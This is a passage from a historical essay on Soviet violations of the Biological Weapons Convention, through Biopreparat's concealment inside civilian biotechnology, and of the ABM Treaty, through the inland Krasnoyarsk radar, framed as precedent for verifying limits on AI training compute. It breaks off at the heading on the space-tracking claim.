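# Secret violations of arms treaties: the Soviet Biopreparat programme, the Krasnoyarsk radar, and what they suggest about secret AI training

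## What the two treaties prohibited

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed two arms-control agreements that it later broke and denied breaking. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force on 26 March 1975, bans biological weapons altogether. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972, restricted defences against long-range nuclear missiles. The Soviet government ran a large biological weapons programme in violation of the Convention, much of it through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian biotechnology organisation. It also built a radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one.

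Satellites detected the radar while it was still under construction. The weapons programme stayed secret far longer, until people who had worked in it fled to the West. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys both treaties among the precedents for a cap on the computing power used to train an AI model. A state that accepted such a cap would be promising not to do something, as the Soviet Union did when it signed both treaties in 1972.

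### Promises not to act

A negative commitment is a promise not to do something, and a state keeps it only if the forbidden activity happens nowhere. A government that promises to scrap a hundred missiles can cut them apart and let the other side count the pieces, but a government that promises to build no missiles has nothing comparable to show. If inspectors visit ninety-nine factories and find only tractors, the hundredth could still be making missiles. Clean visits make a breach less likely but can't rule it out, whereas a single discovery proves one. How much less likely depends on how many places could have held the activity and on whether the inspectors would have recognised it. Verification, the collection and judging of evidence on whether a party keeps an agreement, can therefore give varying degrees of confidence that a state is keeping a negative commitment, but it cannot prove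 it.

Article II of the Biological Weapons Convention gave each party nine months from entry into force to destroy its biological weapons or turn them to peaceful use, after which it was to have none. According to slides from CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, the United States had finished destroying its stocks in 1971 and had invited Soviet officials to see the plants it was converting. The Soviet Union declared on ratifying the Convention in 1975 that it possessed no such weapons. Other countries therefore had no declared Soviet plants to visit or stocks to count, and anyone who wanted to test the declaration had to look for undeclared ones.

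### The Biological Weapons Convention

Under Article I each party undertakes "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" two categories of item. The first is weapons and delivery equipment designed to spread disease or toxins for hostile purposes, which are banned outright. The second is microbes and toxins themselves, which are banned when they are "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful work. The text expressly counts prophylactic work (the prevention of disease) and protective work as peaceful. The drafters used this test instead of a list of forbidden germs because hospitals and vaccine makers handle many of the same organisms as a weapons laboratory. The international lawyer Tuzmukhamedov, in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological ...*, an introductory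 note to the treaty, calls this test a "type/quantity/purpose" criterion.

In practice, whether the Convention prohibits an activity depends mainly on its purpose. A laboratory may keep the anthrax bacterium to make a vaccine, and may grow a good deal of it. The Convention sets no quantity at which vaccine work becomes weapons work. Much of the equipment is dual-use, meaning that it can serve both permitted and forbidden purposes, and a fermenter looks the same from outside in either case. The Convention also does not ban research into defences against biological weapons, as Tuzmukhamedov points out, and testing a vaccine requires an agent to test it against. The British government, which first proposed a separate biological treaty, had wanted to constrain research as well, but the negotiators dropped all mention of it from the final articles.

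Neither treaty set up inspections, though some other arms treaties of the period did. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone created its own agency. The Biological Weapons Convention had no agency, and Ward (2004) describes what verification it had as self-policing by the parties.

The Convention instead gave the parties a procedure for complaints. Article V obliges them "to consult one another and to cooperate in solving any problems" that arise under the Convention. In practice, one government can ask another for an explanation, and the other can give whatever explanation it likes. If that fails, Article VI allows a party to complain to the United Nations Security Council, which may open an investigation that every party promises to cooperate with. The complaint should include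 "all possible evidence confirming its validity". A suspicious government therefore needed evidence before it could ask for an investigation, but the Convention gave it no means of collecting any.

A second flaw mattered even more for the Soviet Union, which, as a permanent member of the Security Council, could veto an investigation of itself. Sims (2001), in *Four Decades of Missed Opportunities to Strengthen the BWC*, recounts that a group of neutral and non-aligned states, led by Alva Myrdal of Sweden, tried to close this gap. They wanted the Council to treat fact-finding as a procedural matter, which cannot be vetoed, and to keep the veto for any later decision. Their amendment was not adopted. When Sims wrote, almost thirty years later, no state had used the complaint procedure.

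The negotiators accepted these terms despite warnings. Non-aligned states had called for strict verification during the disarmament talks in Geneva, according to Pandora Report's *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (2025). According to the U.S. Department of State's history of the negotiations, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological ...*, the UN General Assembly approved the text in December 1971 by 110 votes to none, and France abstained, partly because its representative thought the international controls were inadequate.

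The United States and the Soviet Union did the decisive bargaining. Until 1971 the Soviet Union had insisted on a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons. On 30 March 1971 it accepted a separate treaty on biological weapons, but wanted no verification clauses in it. Between April and August, American and Soviet negotiators reworked the British draft and removed many of its stronger provisions, including a role for the UN Secretary-General in investigating alleged breaches. Sims thinks this happened because Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger wanted almost any convention finished quickly, to clear the way for the last stage of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). Sims was campaigning for a stronger regime when he wrote this, so his account of their motives deserves some caution. CISSM agrees with him about the deletions, and says the two governments removed the verification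 provisions and the ban on research and development.

The United States also had less at stake than with other weapons. Nixon had renounced biological warfare in November 1969, and his government had decided to destroy its stockpile whether or not a treaty followed. ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention* credits this decision with easing agreement. American diplomats argued that states held chemical weapons as a deterrent and would want reliable assurance before giving them up, but that biological weapons raised fewer such problems. A government that is disarming anyway loses nothing by accepting a promise from its rival, even one it cannot check, provided that it does not come to depend on the promise. This reasoning assumes that the rival sees as little use in the weapon as the government does.

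### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

SALT produced the ABM Treaty, which set out its limits and the means of checking them in much finer detail. The reasoning for limiting missile defences was that they would drive the arms race. If each superpower could shoot down some of the other's missiles, each would build more missiles to be sure that enough got through, and then more defences against the other's new missiles. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) traces this reasoning through declassified documents. The Soviet side proposed an explicit ban on nationwide missile defence, and the Americans readily accepted it.

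In Article I of the ABM Treaty, each party undertakes not to deploy ABM systems to defend its whole territory and "not to provide a base for such a defense". The word "base" extends the ban to groundwork, such as a network of large radars to which a state could later add interceptor missiles. The treaty allowed each side two small defended areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than a hundred interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced the two areas to one.

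Radars gave the negotiators particular trouble because they, too, are dual-use. Both countries needed early-warning radars to detect an attack, but a radar that can detect warheads at great distances can also help to shoot them down. In 1970 the American delegation said that the Soviet early-warning radars known in the West as Hen House had "a significant ABM potential".

Article VI(b) barred both sides from deploying early-warning radars in future "except at locations along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". According to a commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, the purpose was to keep such radars from contributing to the defence of places in the interior. An outward-facing radar on the border can detect approaching warheads but cannot track them once they have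 passed overhead. A radar far inland, facing across a broad stretch of its own country, could keep tracking warheads as they came down on targets there, which is when a defender needs to aim interceptors.

A further limit concerned sheer power, and the two delegations put it in a set of agreed statements that they initialled on the day of signature. Agreed Statement F, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements Regarding the Treaty* (1972) reproduces it, applies to phased-array radars, which have a fixed antenna and steer the beam electronically. The measure is the power-aperture product:

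mean emitted power (watts) × antenna area (square metres) ≤ 3,000,000

An antenna of forty metres by thirty, or 1,200 square metres, reaches the ceiling of three million watt-square metres at a mean power of 2,500 watts, roughly what an electric kettle draws. In another agreed statement, the delegations gave the same value to the smaller of the two large ABM radars that each side could have at a defended missile field. In effect, they banned radars more powerful than that ABM radar, unless an exception applied.

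Statement F allowed radars at the permitted ABM sites and test ranges, and early-warning radars that complied with Article VI. It also exempted radars "for the purposes of tracking objects in outer space" and radars used to verify compliance with the treaty. It did not restrict where radars for these last two uses could be built or which way they could face. A large radar that tracks satellites can also track warheads, so its legality could depend on what its owner said it was for. The Soviet government later described the Krasnoyarsk radar as a space-tracking station.

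The parties relied for verification on national technical means, a state's own remote monitoring, mainly by satellite, which needs no access to the other side's territory. Satellite spying predated the treaty, but Article XII formally recognised and protected it. Each party promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring and not to use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means". Neither side had to change its existing construction or assembly practices, however, so a factory that had always worked under a roof could continue to do so. The treaty gave neither party the right to enter the other's facilities.

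Article XIII created the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments could discuss questions that satellite photographs raised but could not answer. Each government sent a commissioner, an executive officer and a delegation. They could take up doubts about compliance, including "situations which may be considered ambiguous", and cases in which one side had unintentionally hampered the other's monitoring. Governments supplied information "on a voluntary basis". The Commission could not impose sanctions, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes, and with only two parties there was no third vote to settle a dispute. The Biological Weapons Convention provided no such forum. According to the commentary from the Federation of American Scientists, every Soviet activity that the United States questioned in the Commission either stopped or turned out to have an acceptable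 explanation. That may be fair for the 1970s, but it is hard to reconcile with the long dispute over Krasnoyarsk.

The Soviet leadership could have withdrawn from either treaty but stayed in both. A party that judged its supreme interests to be in jeopardy could leave the ABM Treaty on six months' notice and the Convention on three. Leaving would have meant giving reasons publicly and freeing the other side from its own promises.

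### Two cases, twenty years

| Date | Biological weapons programme | Krasnoyarsk radar |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | The Convention opens for signature (April) | Nixon and Brezhnev sign the ABM Treaty (May); it enters into force in October |
| 1973–74 | The Soviet government sets up Biopreparat | |
| 1975 | The Convention enters into force (March) | |
| 1979 | Anthrax spores escape from a military facility in Sverdlovsk (April) | |
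| 1983 | | The radar is under construction |
| 1987 | | The Soviet Union halts construction |
| 1989 | Vladimir Pasechnik, director of a Biopreparat institute, defects (October) | The Soviet government admits that the radar breaches the treaty |
| 1990 | The United States and Britain confront Moscow in private (May) | |
| 1991 | Foreign officials make their first visits to suspect sites | |
| 1992 | President Boris Yeltsin orders an end to the programme (April); Russia admits the violation in a joint statement with the United States and Britain (September); Ken Alibek, formerly deputy director of Biopreparat, defects (autumn) | |

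The radar column is shorter partly because of how the two 1972 treaties were worded. Article VI(b) of the ABM Treaty prohibited new early-warning radars unless they were on the periphery of a country's territory and faced outward, and satellites can photograph a radar's location and the direction of its antenna. Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention prohibited work on microbes for non-peaceful purposes, and satellite photographs of a building cannot show the purpose of the work inside.

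## How Biopreparat hid weapons work inside civilian biotechnology

### The decision to expand

The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, at about the time the UN General Assembly endorsed the Convention. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) attributes the decision to the Communist Party's Central Committee under Brezhnev. Milton Leitenberg, an arms control scholar at the University of Maryland, wrote the fullest history of the programme with the microbiologist Raymond Zilinskas. They interviewed about a dozen former Soviet weapons scientists, according to the Federation of American Scientists' review of their book, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Russia has kept its archives on the programme closed, so most of what outsiders know about the decision comes from people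 who heard about it second-hand.

The Soviet Union started a biological weapons programme in 1928. Having one broke no treaty at the time, because the Geneva Protocol, which the country ratified that year, banned only the use of such weapons (Nuclear Threat Initiative, *Russia Biological Overview*). By the late 1960s the programme was producing little, and some commanders wanted to close it because they thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless, according to Zilinskas (2016) in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*. Soviet biology was also backward. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko, with support from Stalin and Khrushchev, had kept genetics out of Soviet teaching and research for decades, and his followers still held senior posts after the government turned against his ideas in 1964.

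Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist with good contacts in the West, used this backwardness to argue for new money. He became a full member of the Academy of Sciences in 1970, in his mid-thirties, and was soon one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the party's highest decision-making body. In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly sent the Central Committee a memorandum urging it to apply genetic engineering to weapons, which he said would need the kind of long and expensive commitment that the state had made to nuclear weapons. This account comes from Vladimir Pasechnik, who later defected. He never read the memorandum but heard about its contents from friends in the Academy.

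Ovchinnikov's main ally in the military was Yefim Smirnov, an army doctor and general who had run the existing programme since the 1950s. Smirnov had to defend it against commanders who wanted to end it, and Ovchinnikov gave him a reason to ask for a bigger one. Smirnov worked inside the General Staff, which planned the Soviet armed forces and had the main say over new weapons.

According to Zilinskas, a top-secret edict of 1971 gave priority to military biotechnology and ordered the creation of Biopreparat, and a second edict in 1974 promoted biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry. The second edict had a real civilian purpose, since the country needed better drugs and crops. It also gave Soviet officials a truthful reason for building new laboratories and hiring biologists.

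### Why sign a ban and expand the programme?

The Convention provided for no inspections, so the Soviet leadership could sign it without giving up the weapons. Refusing would have been awkward when Brezhnev wanted better relations with Washington. Zilinskas cites a remark Brezhnev reportedly made to the Politburo in 1971 that the Soviet Union would go along with the capitalists for a while, because it needed their credits and technology, and would continue its large military programmes in the meantime. The remark, if he made it, fits this case well, but he was defending his whole foreign policy and the quoted words do not mention biological weapons.

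Military need explains the expansion less well. A secret weapon cannot deter an enemy, so the only advantage left was surprise. Zilinskas suggests that the General Staff may have wanted to use disease against American survivors of a nuclear war, and many of the scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed thought the target was China. Leitenberg found that the delivery systems the Soviet military built could not reach the United States, apart from Alaska. Perhaps the planners had uses in mind that they never managed to equip for, or perhaps the programme grew without anyone deciding what it was for.

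KGB officers from the Soviet security service repeatedly told weapons scientists at mandatory briefings that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some of the scientists found the briefings crude. Soviet officials were also unimpressed by the American plants they had been invited to see. Boris Petrovsky, the health minister, toured them with three colleagues in August 1972 and complained that the visit was superficial.

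Zilinskas doubts that the heads of the intelligence services believed their own briefings, because they would have seen reports that the American programme had closed. He notes that Soviet military intelligence, the GRU, often exaggerated American strength to help the armed forces win funding. Lower-ranking generals could not check the briefings. They also tended to read American publications as if they were Soviet ones. In 1970 an American army journal ran an article speculating about biological weapons that would harm only some ethnic groups. In the Soviet Union, such an article would normally have signalled official approval of the idea. Much of the military therefore probably did believe that the Americans were cheating, but the people best placed to correct that belief had reasons not to.

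The United States had encouraged this belief. From 1965 the FBI and the U.S. Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, they used a double agent to claim that the work was continuing in secret. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by mid-year. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) identifies one of the agents as Dmitri Polyakov, a GRU general who was working for the Americans, and asks whether American intelligence had been too clever.

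Historians disagree about how much the deception mattered. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call it "a horrendous mistake" in their book, and according to the Federation of American Scientists' review, it may have reinforced a belief that Soviet officials already held. In his 2014 statement to Congress, Leitenberg concludes from interviews with former Politburo staff, Foreign Ministry officials and senior weapons scientists that it did not affect the decision. He also has Central Committee papers that never mention the deception, but he acknowledges that they do not settle the matter. They date from 1986 to 1992, so they are poor evidence about 1971.

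The earlier history gives some support to his conclusion. In August 1967 the Soviet leadership had issued a secret decree calling for preparations to match the American chemical and biological programme, which did exist at the time. The Western advances in genetics that Ovchinnikov cited were also real. Smirnov could have made his case without a double agent, though a report of secret American work would have helped him against the commanders who doubted him.

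Several of the interviewed scientists thought that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons and wanted the money and influence that came with them. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would not pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas is unsure whether he said it, but the remark fits the way the Soviet state funded science. Few politicians were likely to object, because Brezhnev usually left military questions to the Defence Ministry. The scientists had a reason to prefer this account, since it casts them as biologists who took the only funding on offer. Still, it explains why a failing programme expanded just when genetic engineering appeared, which fear of the United States does not.

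Zilinskas also lists the low risk of discovery among the factors behind the decision. He infers this from the circumstances, because no one has published a Soviet assessment of the risk. The low risk helps to explain why the treaty did not deter people who already wanted the weapons, though not why they wanted them.

### Who controlled the programme

Biopreparat officially belonged to a civilian agency, the Main Administration of the Microbiological Industry. *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* (Bozheyeva, Kunakbayev and Yeleukenov, 1999) reports that the Defence Ministry paid for it and that its head was a lieutenant general. The ministry's Fifteenth Directorate, which Smirnov led until 1985, supervised Biopreparat's institutes and coordinated their work with the military laboratories.

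| Body | Part in the programme |
|---|---|
| Politburo and Central Committee | Approved the expansion |
| Military-Industrial Commission | Oversaw arms production across the ministries and helped to keep the programme going |
| Interagency Council on Molecular Biology and Genetics | Approved the research programmes that Biopreparat carried out |
| Fifteenth Directorate of the Defence Ministry | Directed the programme, ran the main military institutes and supervised Biopreparat |
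| Biopreparat | Ran nominally civilian institutes and factories |
| Ministry of Agriculture | Ran institutes that worked on diseases of livestock and crops |
| Ministry of Health | Ran the anti-plague institutes, which developed vaccines and diagnostic tests |

In 1972 the government secretly set up the Interagency Council, which brought together the Defence Ministry, the ministries of health and agriculture, and the Academy of Sciences. Vladimir Zhdanov, a well-known virologist, chaired it, and Brezhnev and the prime minister, Aleksey Kosygin, personally approved its members. The Military-Industrial Commission had little to do with the original decision, because biotechnology lay outside the industries it knew, but Zilinskas considers the commission crucial to the programme's later survival.

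Other ministries worked in parallel. The Agriculture Ministry had an institute at Gvardeyskiy in Kazakhstan, founded in 1958. Soldiers guarded it, and its director usually held a high military rank. The institute's work belonged to a branch of the programme code-named Ekology, which targeted animals and plants, while another branch, Ferment, dealt with weapons against people.

Sources differ on whether the Health Ministry was part of the weapons programme. Leitenberg counts it among the four main components, alongside the Defence and Agriculture ministries and Biopreparat. Bozheyeva and colleagues describe the Health Ministry's anti-plague institutes as mainly civilian, with no direct links to the weapons centres. They also report that these institutes developed vaccines against microbes that the military had modified, and that senior specialists moved between the two systems. One of them,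 Igor Domaradskij, had run two anti-plague institutes before he helped to found Biopreparat. An institute could evidently do defensive work for a weapons programme without making weapons itself, so whether it counts as part of the programme depends on how broadly the programme is defined.

### The layers of concealment

#### Real civilian work

Biopreparat was a good cover because it did much of the civilian work it claimed to do. Its factories made medicines and vaccines, and by the late 1980s it controlled the Soviet Union's production of both. Soviet molecular biology and genetics really were weak, and *Opening up the secret city of Stepnogorsk* (2010) describes Biopreparat's network as a response to that weakness. Soviet industry already used large-scale microbiology to make drugs and food supplements, so new plants of the same type did not look unusual.

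The civilian setting also helped with recruitment, because students could enter an expanding field of biology without choosing a career in weapons. A translated article in CIA files describes essentially military projects starting under the microbiology administration, with new centres at Obolensk, near Moscow, and Koltsovo, near Novosibirsk. Whole departments at Moscow State University and other Moscow colleges changed their specialisms to train people for the work.

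Some institutes connected with the programme could receive foreign scientists. In October 1989 working groups from the American and Soviet academies of sciences met at the Shemyakin Institute in Moscow to discuss the control of biological weapons (National Academy of Sciences, 1989). Ovchinnikov had directed this institute, and Bozheyeva and colleagues think it may have contributed indirectly to weapons research. The next day the Americans visited the Institute of Military Medicine in Leningrad, which Bozheyeva and colleagues list as a biological weapons facility.

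#### Different stories for different people

Soviet officials called a cover story a "legend", and they varied it according to how much the listener was cleared to know. They told foreign governments that Biopreparat was a civilian organisation, and told people living near the Stepnogorsk plant in Kazakhstan that it made fertiliser. Scientists inside the programme could see that the work was military, and the KGB told them that they were catching up with the Americans.

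Access to the weapons programme itself required an authorisation called F clearance. Zilinskas compares it to the American clearance for the most tightly restricted intelligence. Even so, none of the former scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed had been senior enough to learn how the military meant to use the weapons. Biopreparat's managers were also excluded from the highest decisions.

When Mikhail Gorbachev asked for information about the biological weapons programme, Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, sent him a very selective history in a letter in May 1990. Hoffman (2010) published the letter in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, and concludes that Soviet officials lied to each other as well as to the outside world.

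#### Compartmentation

Soviet officials applied compartmentation to all secret weapons work, so that each person learned only what his own task required. They classified the biological programme even more highly than the nuclear one. The Soviet Union could legally possess nuclear weapons, but after 1975 admitting that it had biological weapons would have meant admitting that it was violating a treaty.

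Between 1990 and 1993 John Hines and his colleagues interviewed former Soviet planners and analysts for a two-volume American study of Soviet strategy. Despite exceptional access to senior planners, they learned nothing about the biological weapons programme, one of the country's largest secret weapons programmes. The words "biology" and "biological" do not appear in the study. Zilinskas takes this as a sign that very few people even in the General Staff knew about the programme. Some of those interviewed may have known and said nothing, since Pasechnik had already defected and the Soviet government was still denying the programme.

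#### Closed places and controlled science

The Soviet Union had many closed towns, which often did not appear on maps and were off limits to outsiders without permission. Some held nuclear plants and others ordinary arms factories, so a fence and armed guards did not identify a site as a biological weapons facility. Dossier Center's investigation *Ужасы нашего городка* (roughly, "Horrors of our little town") describes these towns and notes that even the civilian leaders of the Sverdlovsk region could get no answers from the military or the KGB about the 1979 anthrax outbreak there.

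The Communist Party had to approve the appointment of institute directors, journal editors and even librarians at scientific institutes. The state supervised what scientists told one another, and no Soviet citizen could travel abroad without its permission. A group of talented biologists who stopped publishing and attending foreign conferences might have drawn comment in a country with a free scientific press, but in the Soviet Union there were many innocent explanations for their absence.

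#### Factories in waiting

The programme kept production facilities ready to make weapons on government orders, which planners called mobilisation capacity, instead of a large stockpile. Soviet planners had adopted this approach for biological weapons in the 1950s, when they built factories at Berdsk and Omutninsk that made civilian microbiological products and could switch to weapons in an emergency. Biopreparat took over both factories in 1974.

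Leitenberg counts at least seven or eight such plants across the whole programme, and estimates that together they could have begun producing thousands of tons of material within a year of an order. Bozheyeva and colleagues count six, but include only Biopreparat's own plants. The Soviet Union also held some stockpiles. According to Politburo papers, officials proposed in 1986 to destroy these stockpiles and keep the rest of the programme.

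That proposal makes sense as concealment. A stockpile needs guarded storage and regular maintenance, and is hard to explain innocently if someone finds it. An idle production line is easier to explain, because Article I of the Convention does not mention factories and an owner could say that a large unused plant was awaiting vaccine orders. To disprove this, an investigator would have needed evidence of the owner's plans for war, which would be in documents and the memories of a few people.

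#### Diplomats who did not know

Very few civilian officials had F clearance when the expanded programme began. Most Soviet diplomats could probably deny the programme's existence in good faith, which usually makes a denial more convincing. The secrecy depended on the Foreign Ministry not asking questions, but by January 1990 the ministry had started to ask them. It sent fifteen people a draft resolution on the Sverdlovsk outbreak that proposed exchanging some information with the United States, including on other questions about biological weapons.

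The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected within days that an exchange would contradict the Soviet Union's earlier statements that it had never had biological weapons. Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, withdrew the proposal the next day and blamed "unfortunate ambiguous wording". Two Central Committee staff members still complained that he should not have circulated the draft and had "no right to disclose" the information. Hoffman's documents show that the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, knew about the concealment by this time. Lower-ranking ministry officials could not reveal the secret because they did not know it, but the Soviet government now relied on senior officials who knew the truth to deny it.

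### Stepnogorsk

The plant at Stepnogorsk combined most of these methods on one site. Biopreparat began building it in 1982 in northern Kazakhstan, behind an ordinary biotechnology factory called Progress. The plant's formal name was the Scientific Experimental and Production Base, and outsiders knew it only by a post-box number, 2076. Its main military task was to stand ready for a total-war mobilisation, which planners called the "special time", and it never ran at full capacity.

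Progress hid the new plant from the road and supplied it with electricity and heat, so the secret plant did not need its own. Progress also provided trained staff, and Eduard Perov, a former deputy director of Progress, ran the new site during construction. The secret plant developed some real civilian products, including vaccines, herbicides and medicines, and gave Progress an improved method of making ethanol. Anyone who traced the secret plant's supplies or looked into its staff would have found connections to a legitimate company next door.

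The military connections were harder to see. At the end of 1983 Kanatjan Alibekov, who later defected and called himself Ken Alibek, became the plant's director. The following year a deputy joined him from the Defence Ministry's institute at Kirov. Core staff and equipment came from the military centre at Sverdlovsk, where the 1979 accident had forced the army to cut back its work. Some employees held military rank. On paper the plant answered to Biopreparat, but NTI's *Kazakhstan Biological Overview* names the Fifteenth Directorate as its supervisor.

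Stepnogorsk's role as a uranium centre also provided a cover for the tight security. The town belonged partly to the Ministry of Medium Machine-Building, which ran the Soviet nuclear industry, so guards and restricted entry were normal there.

According to Eurasianet's *Kazakhstans Stepnogorsk*, the local historian Natalya Telezhinskaya always thought there was something different about the guarded fertiliser factory outside town, and she and many of her neighbours suspected that it made biological weapons. Their suspicion had little effect because they had no evidence of what went on inside, and a Soviet citizen had no safe way to raise the matter with a newspaper or a foreign government.

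In 1989 the authorities decided to convert some of the production lines to make human insulin and to mothball the rest. Specialists at the Shemyakin Institute drew up the technical documents for the insulin, a task that required detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment. The Soviet Union collapsed before the conversion took place, but the plan shows that a hospital supplier could have used much of the same equipment as a weapons plant.

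### How large was it?

Figures for the programme's size vary partly because the sources count different things. Leitenberg counts 40–50 research, development and production facilities across all four components, plus the test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Bozheyeva and colleagues give about 40 for Biopreparat alone, as does NTI. Bozheyeva and colleagues also name eleven facilities outside Biopreparat, excluding test sites, which would bring the total to about 51, close to the top of Leitenberg's range.

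Reaching that total, however, requires counting every Biopreparat site, and NTI says only that "many" of them did military work. The military core was smaller: five research institutes, three pilot plants and five dual-use factories, with design bureaus to equip them. A factory that made antibiotics and had no wartime role could be counted as a Biopreparat facility but not as a weapons site.

Some sources put Biopreparat's workforce at 30,000–40,000 and others at over 50,000. Staff at its Stepnogorsk facility grew from 350 in 1984 to about 800 in 1991. As a rough check, if forty facilities had each employed 800 people, the total would have been 32,000, which is within the lower estimate. But Stepnogorsk may not have been typical, and the higher estimate could include people whom another source would assign to a different ministry. All these totals include people who made ordinary medicines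 and others who knew nothing of the military work, so they don't show how many weapons scientists there were. Even at Stepnogorsk in 1991, only about 100 of the 800 staff were researchers.

Sources date Biopreparat's founding to 1973 or 1974, depending on whether they count the political decision or the order that carried it out. Bozheyeva and colleagues date it to a decree that the party and the government issued in 1973. The microbiology administration issued the order creating the organisation in April 1974, and Biopreparat took over existing factories that June. Zilinskas cites an earlier edict, from 1971, but no one outside Russia has seen its text.

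These figures describe the nominally civilian side best, because the defectors and other witnesses had worked there. In an earlier article, Zilinskas called the Defence Ministry's own part of the programme "larger and more important". Its three main institutes were still closed to foreign visitors when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

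## How the Krasnoyarsk radar was built and explained as a space-tracking station

Soviet officials could hardly disguise the radar near Krasnoyarsk the way they could pass off a weapons laboratory as a vaccine institute, because the building was 86 metres high and an antenna covered one side. Their cover story therefore dealt only with the radar's purpose. They said it would track satellites and spacecraft, which the ABM Treaty allowed a radar to do anywhere in the country.

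The station goes by three names. American intelligence analysts called it Abalakovo, after a small town nearby. Russian writers tend to use Yeniseysk, after another town, and diplomats called it Krasnoyarsk, after the nearest large city.

### The gap in the north-east

Early-warning radars detect missiles as they rise above the horizon, which gives a government some minutes to respond before the warheads land. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, describes how the Soviet Union built its network in stages. By January 1979 it had Hen House early-warning radars at six sites. That September the government approved a plan to add a newer type, which Soviet engineers called Daryal. NATO called it Pechora, after the northern town where the first one was being built. Each Daryal had a transmitting antenna and a receiving antenna in separate buildings.

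The 1979 plan called for completing two Daryal radars, at Pechora and at Gabala in Azerbaijan, and building an improved version, the Daryal-U, at Balkhash in Kazakhstan, Mishelevka near Irkutsk, and Yeniseysk. The Yeniseysk radar was to cover a gap in the north-east of the network. Missiles launched from American submarines in the northern Pacific could fly through this gap without any Soviet radar detecting them.

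Podvig doesn't think the gap mattered much. The only American missiles that could exploit it were the C-4s on Trident submarines in the Pacific. These could not reliably destroy missile silos or command bunkers, so they would have been of little use in a surprise strike meant to disarm the Soviet Union. The Soviet government also planned warning satellites over the Pacific, but gave low priority to the control station they needed in the Far East. Soviet planners may have been looking ahead to the more accurate Trident D-5 missile, which did threaten silos, but the satellite delay suggests they were in no great hurry.

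### Why the Defence Ministry built inland

The radar's manufacturers first recommended Norilsk, in the Arctic, and Yakutsk, in eastern Siberia. Both sites reportedly complied with the treaty, although Yakutsk is hundreds of kilometres from the sea and the United States might have objected to a radar there. The Defence Ministry overruled the manufacturers because of the cost and chose Yeniseysk, which was closer to the industrial region of Siberia and had railways and a power supply nearby. Planners also believed that one radar there could replace two further out.

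A radar set far inland covers a broader front at the coast than one built on the shore, because its field of view widens with distance. Podvig gives the width of a Daryal's field of view as about 110 degrees, which makes it nearly 5,000 kilometres across at 3,000 kilometres from the antenna. The disadvantage of building inland is that warheads come above the radar's horizon later. *U.S. Is Challenged on Soviet Radar* (Gelb, 1985) cites calculations by American officials that this delay took about six minutes from the 22 minutes of warning that the Soviet Union could otherwise have had of a submarine attack.

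Some American officials had worked out much of this by 1985. One analyst told Gelb that the Soviet Union had put the radar near the Trans-Siberian railway because it could maintain the radar there, and hoped to "pass it off as a space-tracker". The same group of analysts said Moscow had earlier built two radars on the tundra and had been unable to keep them running. This is doubtful, because Podvig's list of Soviet radar sites includes no such pair. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* quotes another official, who thought the Soviet Union could have complied by building on the periphery "at somewhat higher cost". The newspaper's 1987 editorial *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* said two smaller stations elsewhere could have done the same job legally.

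If the cost explanation is right, the Soviet government broke the treaty to avoid paying for a second radar and for construction in the far north, even though the gap it was closing in its radar coverage posed little danger. This makes the decision look more careless than sinister. However, the ministry was choosing between sites that its own specialists had distinguished, and at least two of their proposals were supposed to comply with the treaty.

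Published accounts give very different distances from the radar to the border, mostly because they measure in different directions:

| Distance | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| More than 450 miles (about 725 km) | Gertz | To the nearest border, with Mongolia |
| 760 km | National Photographic Interpretation Center | To the nearest border |
| About 500 miles (about 800 km) | Gelb | To the Mongolian border |
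| About 4,000 km | Weapons and Warfare | Soviet territory in the direction the radar faced |

The National Photographic Interpretation Center gave its figure in *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), a secret American report based on satellite images. The first figure comes from Gertz's *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation* (1985), a newspaper article that drew on a leaked government report. The longest comes from an unsigned history on the website Weapons and Warfare. Some accounts give 3,000 kilometres instead. There is a case for either figure, because the radar faced 40 degrees east of north, and a line from the site at that angle comes close to the Arctic coast after about 3,000 kilometres, then crosses well over another thousand kilometres of land before it reaches the Bering Sea.

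The shorter distances show that the radar was not on the periphery, and the longer ones show that it faced across the interior. As an early-warning radar, it therefore met neither of Article VI(b)'s requirements.

### The space-tracking claim

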